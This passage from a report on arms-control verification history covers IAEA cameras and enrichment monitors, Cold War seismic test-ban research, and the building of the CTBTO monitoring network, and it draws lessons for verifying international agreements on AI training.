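Other circumstances made it easier to deploy the monitor quickly. The IAEA kept taking some samples for its laboratories in Austria, which could measure enrichment more precisely, so inspectors would still have had measurements if OLEM had failed. The first installation was also small, with several measuring units. *Implementation Day Report*, by Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, notes that Natanz was not enriching uranium on the day the deal took effect, so having the equipment in place on that date did not yet prove that it worked well in routine use there.

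Development also continued after the installation. That same month, Oak Ridge National Laboratory issued a revised report on tests with uranium gas, *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016). Deposits were still a research problem in 2021. Zalavadia's *A Next Generation On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Prototype* describes a new detector arrangement designed to deal with them.

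The table gives the milestones for the cameras and for OLEM, in the same notation as the table for seals.

| Device | First stated concept | Start of funded development | First working prototype | Approval for use | Operation at planned scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Minolta | ? | ? | ? | By 1978 | By the late 1980s |
| MIVS | ? | Late 1980s | By 1990 | By early 1991 | ? |
| DCM-14 | ? | 1993 | By 1998 | 1999–2002 | About 2005 |
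| NGSS | By 2005 | 2005 | By 2011 | By 2014 | Planned for 2020 |
| OLEM | By 1983 | ? | By 2014 | By January 2016 | ? |

The concept date for OLEM is that of the 1983 monitor, which had the same purpose but a different design. MIVS seems to have been the quickest camera to develop, although its starting date is vague. It was also simpler than the digital systems, and it replaced film cameras in facilities that had already accepted surveillance.

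### Sharing equipment and sending data home

In Europe, both the IAEA and Euratom inspect nuclear plants, and giving each its own cameras would be wasteful. The NGSS lets several inspectorates and the host state use the same cameras, and its public-key signatures let each of them authenticate the pictures independently. Hadfi reports that by 2014 the IAEA had established procedures for joint use.

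Sharing an instrument is harder when the plant operator owns it. In one example from the IAEA's handbook, an operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder through a processing area, and inspectors use its readings after additional checks to authenticate them. Data centres already have their own power meters and network-monitoring equipment, so an AI agreement could start with those. Inspectors would still have to make sure the owner had not rigged them.

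Operators can also do some of an inspector's routine work, such as attaching an electronic seal to a cask in front of a camera. An inspector checks the seal later.

Remote transmission saves more visits. RECOVER, an American system tested worldwide during the IAEA's third decade (1977–1986), reported the status of surveillance devices over ordinary telephone lines. The tests showed that remote monitoring was feasible, but the IAEA did not use it routinely until 1997, at least 11 years later. By 2010, 140 of the IAEA's roughly 400 camera systems were sending data to Vienna, as were 93 radiation monitoring systems.

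Hosts have reasons to object. An intruder could exploit a connection that lets the IAEA adjust its equipment from Vienna, and pictures sent immediately show what a plant is doing at that moment. One compromise is to send each picture after a fixed delay, but data on the equipment's condition at once. Operators of AI data centres might find a delay useful for the same reason.

Under the 2015 deal, Iran allowed enrichment monitors and electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors. According to the IAEA, its remote surveillance systems were soon sending 25 percent more images and data each day than before.

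### When the host cuts off access

If the data link fails but nothing else does, the instrument keeps recording and inspectors can collect the data later. A DCM-14 camera with a two-gigabyte card could store up to 150,000 pictures, enough for nearly three years at one every 10 minutes or 104 days at one a minute. Instruments that record data faster fill their storage sooner. Richter describes a radiation analyser designed to store five days of measurements before overwriting the oldest.

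Losing mains power is more serious, because the DCM-14's battery lasts at most 10 days at one picture every 10 minutes. The time stamps show an inspector when the record stopped, but nothing can fill the gap. Inspectors then have to measure the material again, if the host lets them in.

Iran cut off access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings made under the deal but left the cameras running. Data signing is valuable in that situation because inspectors who eventually receive the recordings can check whether anyone has altered them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, leaving no later recordings to recover from those locations.

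A similar gap could do more damage under an AI agreement. Nuclear inspectors who regain access can at least measure the uranium that is still there. An AI developer could finish training a prohibited model in a data centre during the gap and copy it to another site before the inspectors return.

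## Seismic research before the test-ban treaty, 1958 to 1996

A seismometer, which records vibrations in the ground, can detect an underground explosion in another country from thousands of kilometres away, whereas seals and cameras work only where a host lets inspectors install them. Seismology was therefore the obvious way to check a ban on nuclear testing, which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating in 1958. At that point, researchers had only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion to learn from. The United Nations adopted a comprehensive test-ban treaty in 1996, 38 years after negotiations began.

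### Detecting and locating an explosion

An explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, analysts can work out where the explosion happened.

Seismologists first have to decide which signals come from the same event. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) estimates that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from RAINIER, the American underground test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected the test. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. But that recording contained many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so a signal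 alone did not prove that the station had detected the test.

Early location methods could also be badly wrong. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico, in a test called GNOME. The seismic data put it at a depth of about 130 km. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union was proposing, GNOME would have counted as an earthquake, and the area open to inspection would not have included the real site. The error arose because seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions. Analysts could correct for this only where they had data from earlier events.

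### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude, mb, which they calculate from the strength of the waves that pass through the Earth's interior. The usual relation is

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons and a and b are constants for a particular test site. Richards and Zavales give published values for the main American and Soviet sites:

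| Test site | a | b | mb at 1 kiloton | mb at 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 3.92 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 4.45 | 6.08 |

At 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude equals a. At 150 kilotons the logarithm is about 2.18, so the magnitude for Nevada is 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.18, or about 5.68.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would estimate about 470 kilotons and report a serious violation. Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the difference between the sites to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle.

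GNOME gave American scientists their first clear evidence that the relation varied between regions. The constants in the table date from 1981 for Nevada and 1992 for Semipalatinsk, so calibration went on for decades after seismometers could detect the explosions. An inspector using a power meter to estimate computation would also need to calibrate it, because AI chips differ in how much work they do with the same electricity.

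### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop first at some of them. Background noise often hides this first movement. Western experts also pointed out that a host country could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion. Later designers of warhead detectors faced the same authentication problem.

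A much better method compares an event's body-wave magnitude, mb, with its surface-wave magnitude, Ms, which measures the strength of the waves that spread across the ground. Explosions produce weak surface waves for their mb. One explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had about 6.1. That gap was unusually wide. For a set of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, the average difference was 0.8, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times (10^0.8) larger.

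The first results appeared in the early 1960s, too late to influence the negotiations. Later work showed that seismologists could identify 90 percent of events with a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out to sea to be explosions. They could classify the rest by comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with mb.

A state might also try to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American expert panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Experiments with chemical explosives supported the principle, though with a factor below 300. The method was harder to put into practice. The United States planned a cavity for a 100-ton test explosion and expected the work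 to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. The British expected it to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

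The agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new underground tests had made detection look harder, and that the plan's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales find that official American estimates in this period often understated what seismology could do.

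### Vela Uniform and the worldwide seismograph network

In March 1959, the American panel that had examined the cavity idea, chaired by Lloyd Berkner, also recommended a large research programme. The Defense Department started one, called Vela, that September. Vela Uniform was the part that dealt with underground explosions.

Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The Berkner panel proposed about $18 million a year for improvements, plus money for experimental explosions, and the government funded seismology at that level. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), spending on seismology reached $202 million before 1970. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, puts spending on Vela Uniform at about $450 million by 1970, perhaps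 because its figure includes explosions and other work. The agency responsible then cut its seismic research budget from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

One early result was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations in more than 60 countries. All recorded in the same format on photographic paper, so scientists could compare their readings directly. Six of its stations detected the Soviet Union's first underground test in October 1961, only two and a half years after the Berkner panel's report. The network used fairly conventional instruments, and its earthquake records were valuable to science with or without a treaty.

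Ringdal and colleagues say that single stations proved inadequate for monitoring underground tests, so researchers turned to arrays, groups of seismometers whose combined signals stand out better from the noise. The United States built an array in Montana with 525 sensors spread over 200 km. It then paid for another in Norway, completed in 1970, and reduced it from 22 groups of sensors to seven in 1976.

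NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that ran the array, used some of the spare equipment to test a much smaller design. Its experiments began in 1979 with six seismometers spread over about 2 km. The small array's automatic method typically placed events within 30 km of the positions given by the whole Nordic network, which were themselves uncertain by 10 to 30 km or more. Computers were not good enough to run the method in real time until about five years later. A permanent array of 25 sensors opened in 1985, about six years after the first experiments, and became a model for others. The project had a willing host, and an American agency paid for most of it.

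### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the talks had narrowed to a dispute over how many inspections and seismic stations to allow. According to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. In Richards and Zavales's account, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev offered two or three, while the United States would accept seven sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept three.

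Seismology could inform this dispute but not settle it. By August 1962, American data suggested that 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would give a 25 percent chance of visiting the test site, and seven would give 58 percent. Better instruments could reduce the number of unidentified events, but governments would still have to judge whether a 25 percent chance of exposure was enough to deter cheating, and how much spying to tolerate in return for a higher chance.

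Agreement on a number might not have saved the treaty either, because the US Senate probably lacked the votes to approve a comprehensive ban. In July 1963 the three governments instead agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, in a treaty with no verification system of its own. American military leaders supported even this partial treaty only on condition that underground testing continued on a large scale.

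The political limit became clearer in the following years. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the capability Washington wanted in 1963, but a comprehensive treaty was still almost three decades away. Expectations also rose, and SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from a Swedish peace-research institute, observed that some states' demands for verifiability had stayed well ahead of progress in meeting them. Engineers working on AI verification could face the same problem if governments never specify an acceptable chance of missing a prohibited training run.

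### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that a permanent group with a political mandate would achieve more. The UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. The group had members from both Cold War blocs and met for 20 years.

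The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would exchange data through the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication system, with international data centres processing the results. Stations would routinely send short measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and supply the full recorded waveform only on request. Ringdal and colleagues say this design became the basis of the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout, so he had an interest in its reputation, but the two designs share the same main parts.

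The group tested its ideas in three large trials, which Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes from his experience as a member.

| Trial | Dates | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October to December 1984 | Sending signal measurements over the weather network |
| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Sending full waveforms as well, over faster links, to four data centres |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | Running one central data centre continuously |

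The first trial ran for two months from 15 October (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts*). The Group of Scientific Experts noted that this was the first test to use the weather network regularly. Four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the second trial's data. The volume then was about 3 megabytes a day, compared with 36 gigabytes in 2025.

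Console reports few outright failures, and the group's later changes are the best guide to the trials' weak points. After the first trial, the group stopped relying on measurements alone, which had left analysts elsewhere unable to examine the underlying signal. In 1991, during work on the second trial, it was already considering satellite links for a future system (Group of Scientific Experts, 1991). For the third trial, it replaced the four parallel centres with one.

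That trial came closest to a working system. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre in Arlington catalogued 99,212 events. The trial began with seismic data and later added data from the other kinds of sensor that the treaty required. Its software went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna, and construction of the full network followed.

### Research without a treaty in prospect

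Negotiations for the 1996 treaty began in January 1994 and took less than three years. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work. The dates only partly support the conclusion that research done with no treaty in prospect made the network possible.

Vela Uniform began during test-ban talks. *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, an early paper, explains that the United States would sign a treaty only if it had an effective control system, so the research was meant to remove an obstacle to agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts started as the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened another round of talks, and those talks created the interest in small arrays. GSETT-3 began a year after the final negotiations started.

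The claim fits the years between negotiations better. The first two trials took place when no one was negotiating a comprehensive ban, and seismologists refined the comparison of Ms and mb during the long gap after 1963. But the United States also paid for research in that gap because it wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. Richards and Zavales credit the great improvements in seismic monitoring to this practical work. Governments would need a comparable reason to keep funding research on AI verification when talks stall.

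Not all of this research was necessary to build a useful network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 1958 design would have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, which is more sensitive than the magnitude of about 4 that negotiators wanted at the time. Governments in 1958 could not have known this, and they did not yet have the Ms–mb comparison to tell explosions from earthquakes. Building part of the network early might have shown sooner how small an event it could detect and how to identify what it detected.

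Measured by the five milestones, the seismic network had a stated concept in 1958, funding from 1959, a full prototype in 1995 and approval in the 1996 treaty. The 36 years from funding to prototype are a poor estimate of the engineering time, because for much of that period no government was trying to build an international network. A better estimate is the 17 years from the group's 1978 design to the full prototype, during which the group met only periodically and computers and data links improved greatly.

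## Building the test-ban monitoring network since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. A preparatory commission in Vienna has been building it since 1997. The commission is known as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the name of the permanent body that will exist only once the treaty enters into force. By October 2026, 30 years after the treaty opened for signature, about 91 percent of the facilities had met their specifications. But the network had already recorded a nuclear test in 2006, when little more than half of it was ready.

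### Four kinds of sensor

A state could set off a nuclear explosion underground, underwater or in the air, so the network uses four technologies. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the status of each at the end of 2025.

| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Vibrations in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Vibrations in the ground, to supplement the primary stations | 120 | 110 |
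| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at 40 sites, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The first three technologies can detect and locate an explosion, but only radioactive material can show that it was nuclear. The ocean network is small because low-frequency sound can travel thousands of kilometres through water. According to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026), six of its stations use underwater microphones (hydrophones) cabled to the shore. The other five use seismometers on land, which pick up the vibrations when the sound reaches the coast.

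### From an Australian seismometer to a bulletin

In September 2017, North Korea carried out its largest nuclear test about 7,000 km from Warramunga, a primary seismic station in Australia. Dnevnik.hr's *Australski stručnjak upozorava svijet*, a Croatian news report, draws on an article by the station's director, Hrvoje Tkalčić. Warramunga has 24 seismometers and eight infrasound sensors spread over 20 km of savanna, and its data on North Korea's tests were among the first to reach Vienna. A signal like this one becomes a bulletin in five steps:

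1. The fastest seismic wave takes roughly ten minutes to reach Australia. It arrives at each seismometer at a slightly different time, and the differences show which direction it came from.
2. The station turns the readings into digital data and authenticates them.
3. A private communications network, which uses satellite, cellular, internet and land links, carries the raw data to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time.
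4. Software at the centre looks for signals from different stations that could have the same source, and groups them into a list of possible events with a time and place for each.
5. Analysts check and correct the list, then issue it as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. States that have signed the treaty can get both the bulletin and the raw data.

The data centre leaves it to the states to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Many of them have their own national data centres to examine the evidence.

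One old worry about seismic monitoring was that a host country might switch a seismometer's wires to reverse its signal. In CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), government experts recommended authenticating all the network's data. They wanted hardware or software authenticators at each station, and they wanted the data centre to check that stations in the same region agreed with each other. An authenticator downstream of the switched wires would sign the false signal as genuine, but to pass the comparison between stations, the host would also have to fake matching signals at its neighbours' stations.

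The fourth step is still improving. In 2025 the experts approved new machine-learning software, NET-VISA, to produce the list that the analysts start from. The communications network was available 96.6 percent of the time that year, against a target of 99.5 percent. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites, without which the figure would have been 99.6 percent.

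Radionuclide stations are much slower, because air has to carry the radioactive material to them. When one detects something suspicious, analysts use weather models to work out where the air came from.

### How a station is built

The treaty prescribes where each station goes, so a survey team has to find out whether a station can work there. In 1997 the experts planned surveys for 55 stations and wanted to buy and install equipment for 19 more.

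CTBTO also negotiates an agreement with each host state that, among other things, exempts its equipment from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these were in force. Facilities can be certified without one. The other 39 host states had signed nothing, but only 30 facilities were uncertified, so at least nine of those states must have had a certified facility. But equipment can get stuck in customs, which delays both repairs and new stations.

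A contractor then builds the station. Some governments have built stations with their own money and deducted the cost from their contributions to CTBTO. CTBTO reports that France's Atomic Energy Commission built infrasound stations in Côte d'Ivoire and Mongolia this way. Construction can be quick. In Madagascar, another French team built an infrasound station between November 2000 and August 2001, and CTBTO made its certification visit in September, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*.

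CTBTO counts a station as installed once it is ready for testing. It certifies the station after tests show that it meets all technical specifications and sends reliable data to Vienna. (Certification here does not cover whether a device leaks the host's secrets.) A station must be online at least 98 percent of the time. If a later repair or upgrade significantly changes its performance, CTBTO has to review the certification.

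Even the certification rules took time to write. In 1997, the experts still listed planning for certification among their tasks, and CTBTO's *Guidelines for station operators on certification of IMS radionuclide stations* came out in January 2000. The first certifications followed that year.

### The number certified by year

CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* (2008) puts the total at 83 by the end of 2003. Later figures come from CTBTO's annual reports for 2005, 2006, 2020, 2022 and 2025, except the 2019 figure, which is from *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. Subtracting each year's new certifications gives the totals for 2002 and 2004.

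| Date | Certified facilities | Share of 337 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | 47 | 13.9% |
| End of 2003 | 83 | 24.6% |
| End of 2004 | 124 | 36.8% |
| End of 2005 | 162 | 48.1% |
| End of 2006 | 193 | 57.3% |
| 2019 | 300 | 89.0% |
| 2020 | 302 | 89.6% |
| 2022 | 304 | 90.2% |
| End of 2025 | 307 | 91.1% |
| October 2026 | 308 | 91.4% |

The last row adds one Antarctic station, which the CTBTO certified on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). The row is based on the assumption that nothing else changed during the year.

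CTBTO (2006) reported 167 facilities around mid-2006, so the network passed the halfway mark of 169 in the second half of that year, ten years after the treaty opened for signature. It reached 90 percent, or 304 facilities, by 2022, after about 26 years, and 308 after 30 years.

The CTBTO certified 146 facilities from 2003 to 2006, about 37 a year. At the end of 2006, extrapolating from that pace would have misleadingly suggested that the network would be complete by the end of 2010. Between 2020 and October 2026, the CTBTO added only six facilities, about one a year. At that rate, the remaining 29 would take until the mid-2050s, but this is a poor forecast because a single political agreement could open up several sites at once, while other sites may stay closed indefinitely.

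Early progress was fast partly because the CTBTO could start with the easier sites. For 1997, the experts planned to build on existing facilities, and seismologists had been running stations in many of the right places for decades.

### Why the last tenth is so slow

Some of the remaining sites were extremely hard to reach. The hydroacoustic station in the Crozet Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean, took nearly 20 years to complete. CTBTO (2017) describes the station as one of the organization's longest and most complicated engineering projects. Its six hydrophones send signals through underwater cables about 50 km long.

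The Antarctic station certified in October 2026 is at Palmer, an American research base. CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* says the station's coordinates had been defined nearly three decades earlier. The engineers crossed from South America in a 24-metre sailing boat, lived on it and carried the equipment to each site by hand. Because fuel was hard to deliver, they designed the station to run on solar power and batteries and to use half as much power as other stations. They spent several years preparing, 20 days installing the station and about seven months getting it certified.

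Politics has delayed other sites, and CTBTO can't choose more willing hosts because the treaty fixes the locations. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, reported slow progress in Egypt, Iran and four states that had not signed the treaty (India, North Korea, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia). Nearly half of China's stations were still uncertified. CTBTO certified another Chinese station in 2025. It credits political agreements with progress in several states where little had happened before (CTBTO, 2025).

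A government's position on the treaty doesn't always predict how it treats the stations. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Shortly afterwards, in December, the CTBTO certified the last of Russia's 32 facilities, as TASS's *Russia completes its segment of global system to detect nuclear tests* reports. The United States has never ratified the treaty but hosts more of the network than any other country.

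Funding is another problem. Hiroshima for Peace also reported that Iran had lost its vote in the commission because it owed at least two years' contributions, and that South Korea and South Africa had paid only part of what they owed. It is hard to tie a particular station's delay to unpaid contributions. The link between money and delays is clearer for the auxiliary seismic stations, because the treaty makes host countries pay the running costs, which some developing countries struggle to do. Seven of the eight stations that were installed but not certified at the end of 2025 were auxiliary seismic stations.

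CTBTO also has to replace stations that wear out or break. In 2025 it certified one new station but worked on 62 projects to rebuild or re-equip existing facilities, finishing 13. Signatories then froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, while more of the original equipment was nearing the end of its life.

The longest repair was at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. The hydroacoustic station there has two sets of three hydrophones, and in March 2014 the cable to the northern set broke on the seabed 189 km from shore. According to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, the northern set sent no data for 12 years. In June 2026 a specialised ship lifted both ends of the cable and joined them with a new length, and the hydrophones still worked.

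That break also shows that the count of certified stations can include stations that are not fully working. When the CTBTO certified the Crozet station in June 2017, it announced that the hydroacoustic part of the network was complete, although half of the Diego Garcia station had not worked for three years. The 11 hydroacoustic stations were not all fully operational until 2026. A register of approved AI monitoring devices could mislead in the same way unless it also recorded which devices were working.

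### The noble-gas experiment

Rock can trap the radioactive particles from an underground nuclear explosion. Xenon is more likely to escape through cracks because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. Radioactive xenon detected at a monitoring station may therefore be the only evidence from a distance that an underground explosion was nuclear.

Xenon monitoring started well behind seismology. By 1997, seismologists had run international trials for more than a decade. Experts meeting that year recommended specifications for seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations, but were still discussing how to choose the 40 radionuclide stations that would also measure noble gases such as xenon.

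The equipment was also less mature. A xenon station has to draw in a large volume of air, separate out a tiny amount of xenon and measure its radioactivity, all without an operator. It has to do this quickly because xenon-133, one of the main isotopes it looks for, has a half-life of about five days. From 1999, the International Noble Gas Experiment compared automatic systems from France, Russia, Sweden and the United States.

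Even with working equipment, analysts have to know the normal xenon background at a station before they can recognise a test. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, and this background varies a great deal from place to place and day to day. A European Union project to study it began in 2008 and was still running in 2025, when the CTBTO had mobile xenon detectors at three places in Japan.

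At the end of 2025, CTBTO had certified 26 of the 40 planned noble-gas systems, or 65 percent, compared with 91 percent of the seismic stations. Only five of the 16 laboratories were certified to analyse noble gases. CTBTO was already installing a new generation of detectors, including five in 2025, before it had certified all 40 planned systems.

Inspectors at an AI data centre would have a similar problem with background activity, because ordinary commercial work uses power and moves data between chips, as prohibited training does. Inspectors would need records of normal operation to tell the two apart, and collecting those records could take longer than building the sensors.

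### North Korea's nuclear tests, 2006 to 2017

North Korea announced nuclear tests in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (two) and 2017. The network detected all six, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, and its Warramunga station recorded each of them.

North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, was the hardest for the network to detect because it was the smallest and the network was least complete. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban* (2007). CTBTO (2007) says that fewer than 60 percent of all stations were contributing data at the time, and that states received reliable data within hours.

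The body-wave magnitude was about 4.1 for the 2006 test and about 6.1 for the 2017 test. To turn these into yields, analysts need the constants a and b for the test site, and North Korea's site has no published series of tests with known yields from which to calculate them. The constants for the two better-known sites give a rough idea of the uncertainty:

| Test | Yield with Semipalatinsk constants | Yield with Nevada constants |
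|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 0.3 kilotons | About 1.7 kilotons |
| 2017 | About 160 kilotons | About 490 kilotons |

The network's measurements therefore left no doubt that the 2017 explosion was hundreds of times larger than the first, but the choice of constants alone changed the 2017 yield estimate by a factor of three.

These six tests are strong evidence that the network can detect an explosion of about a kiloton at a known site. They are weaker evidence that it could catch a state trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests. *Less testing was a choice*, by CTBTO executive secretary Floyd, puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. If a large underground cavity weakened the signal tenfold, as an American panel thought likely in 1959, a 5-kiloton test would look like a 500-tonne one.

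The 2006 test also helped CTBTO build the rest of the network. CTBTO reported that signatories called after the test for early completion of the system, including the noble-gas stations. Over the following year, the number of stations grew by nearly 20 percent.

### Useful long before complete

The network was useful ten years after the treaty opened for signature, but is still incomplete after 30. In 2016, CTBTO said the network was already performing much better than the treaty's negotiators had expected, according to Global Issues' *CTBTO to Install Two Nuclear Monitoring Stations in Ecuador* (2016). EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* judged that the network could do its main job with about 85 percent of its facilities certified. CTBTO has an interest in saying its network works well, but the record of North Korea's tests supports that claim. More stations still make small explosions easier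 to detect and locate, and they keep the network working when others fail.

The treaty requires the system to be ready when the treaty enters into force, 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). The system therefore has no firm completion deadline, which makes it easier to put off the most difficult stations, and the 30 years since 1996 partly reflect how long governments have been willing to wait.

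Until the treaty is in force, no state can demand an on-site inspection to settle whether a suspicious explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO can practise inspections and improve the equipment, but a real inspection would need the host's consent. About 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026, according to *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Chernenko's interview with Floyd in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

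Signatories have kept paying for the network anyway. They get data on foreign nuclear tests from it, and by the end of 2025, 22 states had also signed agreements to use it for tsunami warnings. An AI monitoring system built before a treaty was in force would need similar benefits, such as helping data-centre owners detect stolen computing time, to survive a long wait.

AI monitoring would probably have to be closer to complete than the IMS before it was useful. A seismic station in Australia can record an explosion in North Korea, so stations elsewhere can partly make up for a missing one. But a network tap monitors only the machines it is attached to. If inspectors had taps in 57 percent of the world's AI data centres, the IMS's level of completion at the end of 2006, a developer could train a prohibited model in a data centre without one.

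## Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Test-ban stations can show that a state has exploded a nuclear weapon, but not how many it still has. American and Russian treaties have limited warheads mostly by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributing an agreed number of warheads to each. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to check that a sealed container holds a warhead. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call this a qualitatively new problem, because the inspector has to confirm that the object is a warhead without learning anything secret about its design.

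### What a detector would reveal

Warheads contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, and these emit gamma rays and neutrons. Ordinary safeguards instruments measure this radiation in enough detail to reveal information about a warhead's design. Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development* explains that a gamma-ray spectrum (the number of gamma rays at each energy) can show which isotopes an object contains, put a lower limit on its mass and indicate how thick the surrounding material is. Russia classifies even the isotopic composition of its weapons plutonium, although the United States made that of its own plutonium public in 1964.

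Even a willing host could not simply share the data, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire such weapons. Shea points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this logically covers giving design secrets to the IAEA.

Unlike the New START neutron detector, an instrument for confirming real warheads has to collect secret data. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) concludes that the host must therefore supply the instrument. This makes certification easier but authentication harder, because the inspector has to trust a machine that the other side built.

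### Attributes and templates

The attribute method tests an object against a few agreed thresholds. It checks whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether its mass exceeds a set amount, such as 2 kilograms. The system does not have to store any secret data, and inspectors can test it on unclassified plutonium.

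But a suitable lump of plutonium would pass all three tests without being a warhead. The mass threshold also has to be low enough not to reveal how much plutonium a real weapon contains. The United States has declassified the fact that every plutonium core, or "pit", in its weapons has at least 500 grams, so a 500-gram threshold would reveal nothing new about American weapons. It has also said that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one bomb. A host could divide that amount among seven objects, and each would pass a 500-gram test.

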